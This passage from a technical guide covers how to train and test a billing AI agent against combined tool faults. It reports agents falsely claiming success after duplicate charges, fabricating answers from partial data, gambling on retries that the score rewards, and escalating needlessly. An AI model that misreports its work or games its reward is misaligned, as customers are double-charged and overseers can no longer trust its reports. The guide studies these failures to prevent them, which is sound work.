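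Each method needs several training runs, because chance can affect the outcome more during training than during testing. Tiboni and colleagues used ten runs per method and found that the growth of ADR's ranges varied considerably between runs. With five runs for each of the four methods, the full experiment would take about 3.5 million episodes, or roughly 15,500 GPU-hours if each episode used as much GPU time as in the travel-planning study.

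A pilot with three faults would be much smaller, with 9 single cells and 27 pair cells. One training run would take about 40,000 episodes if the programme retests one cell per round. Twenty runs would need around 3,500 GPU-hours. The three faults should include a timeout and a stale read, since together they can cause a double charge through a known mechanism.

If ADR matches the grid on the pair cells, separate ranges are enough for that environment. If the version without gates matches the grid, the developer can skip the gates and include more pairs. The grid would be worth its extra tests only if an agent trained with it makes fewer double charges than agents trained with either alternative, without being slower or less successful on clean tasks.

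## Judging the trained agent and avoiding false success

An agent can pass every cell of the grid and still be unfit to send invoices, because the score may reward the wrong outcome or the cells may not resemble the real service's failures. It can also fail a cell because no agent could pass it.

### Combinations with no safe way to finish

Li proved that checking can't guarantee exactly one charge when a charge times out, the service ignores idempotency keys, and a late charge can take any length of time to appear.

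A simple score then rewards the agent for guessing. In the earlier example, half of the timed-out charges fail, 30% take effect at once and 20% take effect late, but the agent can't see which of these happened. It checks an up-to-date list and finds nothing, which rules out a charge that took effect at once. The probability is then 0.5/0.7, or 71%, that the original charge failed and 29% that it will take effect late. If the score is 1 for exactly one charge and 0 otherwise, retrying earns 0.71 on average and leaving the charge alone earns 0.29, whatever the agent reports. Training therefore favours retrying, which causes a double charge in 29% of these cases. The agent still doesn't pass a 90% gate, because even the best guess scores only 71% on average.

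A success rate close to the share of lucky outcomes is a sign that the agent is gambling. Sorting the episodes by hidden outcome makes the gambling obvious. The agent can't tell failed charges from late ones, so it gets nearly all of the failed ones right and nearly all of the late ones wrong. In LIMBO, Li compared pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, about as often as in two runs of an identical episode (82%).

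The remedy is to define acceptable outcomes before training.

| What the agent can find out | Acceptable response to a timed-out charge |
|---|---|
| The service honours the original key | Repeat with the same key until a confirmation arrives |
| Late charges have a known maximum delay | Wait, check, and charge again only if the list shows nothing |
| No key and no known maximum, but a person can check | Ask the person and act on the answer |
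| No key, no known maximum, and nobody answers | Leave the charge alone and report it as uncertain |

The sandbox has to make these responses possible. LIMBO's simulated operator answers after 15 simulated minutes or, in one condition, never. The final report also has a field for operations whose outcome the agent considers uncertain. *FinalityBench* (2026) describes another benchmark for financial agents, in which the correct outcome is to prepare a payment and leave it for a person to approve.

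The score must then make honesty worth more than the gamble. If an honest report of uncertainty earns e and a duplicate costs c, the report is the better choice when

e > 0.71 − 0.29c

With c = 1, the honest report is better only if e is above 0.43. When c is above 2.5, it is better even if e = 0.

Giving credit for stopping can teach an agent to give up on solvable tasks. If stopping always earned 0.5, an agent that completes a solvable task only 40% of the time would do better by giving up. The credit should apply only to fault combinations with no safe way to finish, and the developer should identify these from what the agent could know, such as the tool's documentation. If the credit depended on the hidden outcome, the same cautious report would earn it in some episodes but not others.

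### Keeping or removing unsolvable tasks

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues decide in advance whether each training task can be solved with the original tool, only with an alternative, or not at all. A blocked tool stays blocked for the whole episode. Otherwise, an agent that retries everything could look robust merely because the failures happened to clear. Each call to any other tool has a 40% chance of a random fault, up to five faults per episode.

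Chen and colleagues gave no reward for correct stopping because they feared it would encourage the agent to stop too early. They used the prompt to instruct the agent when to hand over a task. Escalation rose from 23.7% before the unsolvable tasks entered training to 33.3% in later phases, but this overall rate can't show whether the agent gave up on the right tasks. In the last phase, where a quarter of the tasks are unsolvable, training ends early if the agent keeps escalating too much. The final test leaves out unsolvable tasks because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. It therefore remains unclear whether the agent learned when to stop.

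*Agent-Reflex* instead keeps a task with injected faults only if it has a recovery that a program can verify. This filter prevents stalled gates, but the agent never practises leaving a task unfinished.

For the invoice agent, it would be better to filter the tasks and then inspect the rejects. Some will be broken, and the developer should delete them. The others have no safe way to finish and can form a separate group, perhaps 10% of training, with its own acceptable outcomes and gate.

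### Measuring more than completion

A test can also miss a duplicate on tasks that the agent could have finished safely. For each required effect j, such as one charge to one customer, Li counts how many times the effect happened during the episode (xⱼ) and how many copies remain at the end (ℓⱼ). An ordinary completion test checks only ℓⱼ, so a customer whom the agent charged twice counts as charged. Checking the final state more closely doesn't solve the problem, because a correct final state can hide an extra action that nobody can undo, as Zhu and colleagues note. A second email to a customer is an example.

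With rⱼ as the required number, a developer can keep five separate measures.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Completion | Episodes in which every ℓⱼ is at least rⱼ |
| Duplicates | Extra effects, xⱼ − rⱼ, including those the agent later undid |
| Omissions | Missing effects, rⱼ − ℓⱼ |
| Unnecessary escalation | Episodes that the agent handed to a person although it had a safe way to finish |
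| False claims of success | Episodes reported as complete although an effect is missing or a duplicate remains |

The next table shows two invented agents that each handle 1,000 invoices with one charge per invoice.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 900 | 900 |
| Charged twice | 70 | 4 |
| Left uncharged | 100 | 100 |
| Handed over unnecessarily | 0 | 45 |
| Falsely reported as complete | 150 | 6 |

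Both agents complete 90% of their tasks, but only Agent A would cause many complaints. In training, Agent A needs a penalty for duplicates and false claims, while Agent B needs practice finishing tasks it can complete safely.

Paired tasks are a good way to measure unnecessary escalation. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, *AgentAbstain*, pairs tasks where the agent should act with variants where it should hold back. A billing version could use the same timeout twice, once with a documented maximum delay and once without. An agent that escalates in both cases has ignored the documentation.

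A developer who adds the five measures into one score must keep many completed tasks from outweighing a few double charges. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) disqualify a success if the agent broke a rule, misreported data or claimed an action it hadn't taken, among other violations. They applied these checks to three models on simulated airline and retail tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed the checks, and the share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5 judged most of these violations and was also one of the models tested, so the exact figures are less certain than counts from a ledger. The same rule would suit the invoice agent's reward, with an episode that includes a double charge earning nothing for its completed work.

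### Checking what the agent claims

The agent's own report can't replace these measures, since most agents in LIMBO reported success after duplicating a write. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that, out of 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases. The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could also check the result. Independent checking may explain the difference, but telecom was the only domain that had it.

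Language models aren't good at catching false claims of success. Advani tried five as judges, with several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even with the full list of requirements. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, so it could be useful for choosing live cases to review. Neither method is necessary in a sandbox, because the grader can compare the agent's claim with the ledger.

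The rate of false claims also depends on the fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* sorts 2,100 runs with faults into correct answers, fabrications and honest failures. Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs where the tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15% of runs where it denied access. According to the paper, agents tend to accept partial data without noticing the problem. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't reduce it for partial data, where the rate was 38% before and 40% after. A stale list of charges is probably just as hard to notice, because it looks like a normal reply. The developer should therefore count false claims separately for each combination, and shouldn't expect a line in the prompt to fix them.

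### Faults that share a cause

Logs of real failures can show which combinations deserve the most attention. *Agent-Reflex* draws on 24,510 errors from 177,700 tool returns on nine public benchmarks, a rate of 13.8%. Unavailable servers made up 33.6% of the errors, timeouts 14.7%, rate limits 4.5% and lost network connections 0.3%. Training balances the families of error, so lost connections were about 40 times as common among the injected faults as among the logged ones. A test with the same mixture as training wouldn't predict the agent's performance in use.

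These logs have gaps that matter for double charges. They come from benchmarks rather than a live billing service, and some of the errors are the agent's own, such as invalid arguments. Searching for error messages also misses stale reads, which look like ordinary successes. To find them, the developer has to compare each reply with the service's record of what had happened by then.

Separate fault rates also don't determine how often faults occur together. If 5% of writes time out and 5% of checks are stale, both faults could affect the same write anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time. Suppose the database is overloaded 5% of the time, and each fault has a 60% chance of occurring during an overload and a 2% chance otherwise. Given the state of the database, the two faults are independent.

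Chance of a timeout = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 4.9%

Chance of both = 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 1.8%

A stale check also has a 4.9% chance of occurring. A sandbox that draws the two faults independently at these rates would produce both only 0.24% of the time, while the real service would produce this dangerous pair almost eight times as often. Retries would also be riskier, because during an overload the second attempt has a 60% chance of timing out, which may prompt the agent to send a third.

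The typical sign of a shared cause is an agent that does well in the sandbox but makes duplicates in bursts during a trial with the real service. To correct the sandbox, the developer can draw the state of the service (normal, overloaded or down) and then the faults that go with it, or replay whole stretches of the log. Either way, the log has to record the time, service and operation for every call, so that the developer can match a timeout with the checks that followed it.

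The more separate outages a developer has recorded, the better they know how often faults occur together. Six outages may include thousands of timeouts, but they are only six examples of the faults an outage can cause. A combination that never appears in such a small sample should stay in the tests if it could cost a customer money.

### Finding the cause of a failure

An episode with several faults can fail because of one of them, because of their combination, or for some unrelated reason. The developer can find out by removing faults:

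1. Restore the starting state and run the episode ten more times without changes.
2. Remove one fault, run it ten times, put the fault back, and do the same for each of the others.
3. Run it ten times with no faults.

With two faults, the interaction test runs a single task under these four conditions. The table shows how to read some possible results.

| Failures with both faults | Without the timeout | Without the stale read | Without either | Likely cause |
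|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The combination |
| 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The timeout alone |
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Either fault by itself |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The task, not the faults |
| 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Probably chance |

The unchanged runs are essential because the developer chose this episode because it failed. If the agent normally fails it once in ten attempts, a single rerun will probably succeed no matter which fault the developer removes, and the removed fault will appear to have caused the failure.

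To find which fault causes a failure, the developer can test the agent with all the faults present, with each fault removed in turn, and with no faults. With three faults, the test has five versions and takes 50 episodes, including repeats. If no single removal helps but the fault-free version succeeds, the next step is to remove the faults two at a time. Removing a rate limit also removes the wait it imposed, so the developer should replace it with a delay of the same length. Some outcomes need fewer repeats than others. When Li ran 868 episodes twice under identical conditions, the two runs agreed in 96% of cases on whether a duplicate occurred.

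Having a language model read the log and name the cause works poorly when there are several faults, although it would be quicker. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which the agents of a simulated rehabilitation clinic question one another and then vote on what went wrong. With the best of three models, the vote identified exactly the right components in 68% of sessions with one fault and 29% of sessions with several. A single model that read the whole log identified them in 4% to 19% of sessions with several faults, depending on the model.

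The procedure received the number of faulty components in advance, which helped it reach even 29%. Discussion between the agents lowered accuracy. When each agent assessed the session and voted without seeing the others' views, the best model's accuracy over all sessions was 63%, compared with 42% for the full procedure. The faults were mistakes by agents, a sensor and a parent, so these percentages may not apply to tool failures. But a timeout followed by a stale read also leaves more than one suspicious entry in the log. A model's guess can help decide which fault to remove first, and the reruns can then show whether the guess was right.

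### The acceptance test

The final test uses an agent that has stopped learning and tasks that it has never seen. For the six-fault environment, it could have these parts:

| Part | Cells | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 1 | Whether training made the agent slow or timid |
| Single faults | 18 | Whether it handles each fault at each level |
| Pairs from training | 108 | Whether its skills carry over to new tasks |
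| Held-out pairs | 27 | Whether it can handle pairs it never practised |
| Held-out orders | 5 | Whether it relies on a familiar sequence |
| No safe way to finish | 6 | Whether it asks for help or reports uncertainty |

At 240 episodes per cell, the 165 cells take 39,600 episodes. The 27 held-out cells come from keeping three of the 15 pairs out of training. Those three pairs shouldn't include the timeout with the stale read, because the agent needs practice with its most dangerous combination. A developer who wants to test an agent that hasn't trained on that pair can leave it out of a separate training run. To test a held-out order, the developer might always place a rate limit after the timeout in training and before it in the test.

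Blind retrying and immediate stopping are too weak to be the only reference policies in a fair comparison, and Zhu and colleagues call for a strong one that combines checking, waiting and keys. They also count every assigned episode, not just the tasks that each method can complete without faults. Otherwise, agents would be judged on different tasks, and a weak agent might be judged only on easy ones.

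The developer should set the requirements before seeing any results, then report every cell, starting with the worst. The figures here are invented. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which remain usable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

| Cell, 240 episodes | Acceptable outcomes | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout and stale read, both at level 3 | 85% (80–89%) | 10% (7–14%) |
| Timeout and rate limit, both at level 3 | 95% (91–97%) | 0.8% (0.2–3.0%) |
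| Clean tasks | 97% (94–99%) | 0% (0–1.6%) |

These three cells average 92%, which would pass a 90% threshold, but in the top row the agent double-charges one customer in ten when those two faults occur together.

Even in the last row, which shows no duplicates in 240 episodes, the true duplicate rate could be as high as 1.6%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,840 episodes without a duplicate, so the developer should focus most of the extra testing on the few cells where a mistake moves money.

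These intervals assume independent episodes. Li corrects for similar tasks by replacing the number of episodes n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of episodes per task template and ρ is how strongly results within a template resemble one another. If the 240 episodes come from 12 templates and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only 50 independent ones. A success rate of 90% would then have an interval of 79% to 96%, instead of 86% to 93%.

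The worst cell also tends to look worse than it is. If the true success rate were 90% in all 153 cells with one or two faults, the lowest result would still be around 85% by chance. The developer should retest the ten worst cells on new tasks and report both results. If a cell fails again, removing its faults one at a time will show what to train next. Until the agent passes, the billing software can block repeated charges when those faults occur and send them to a person.
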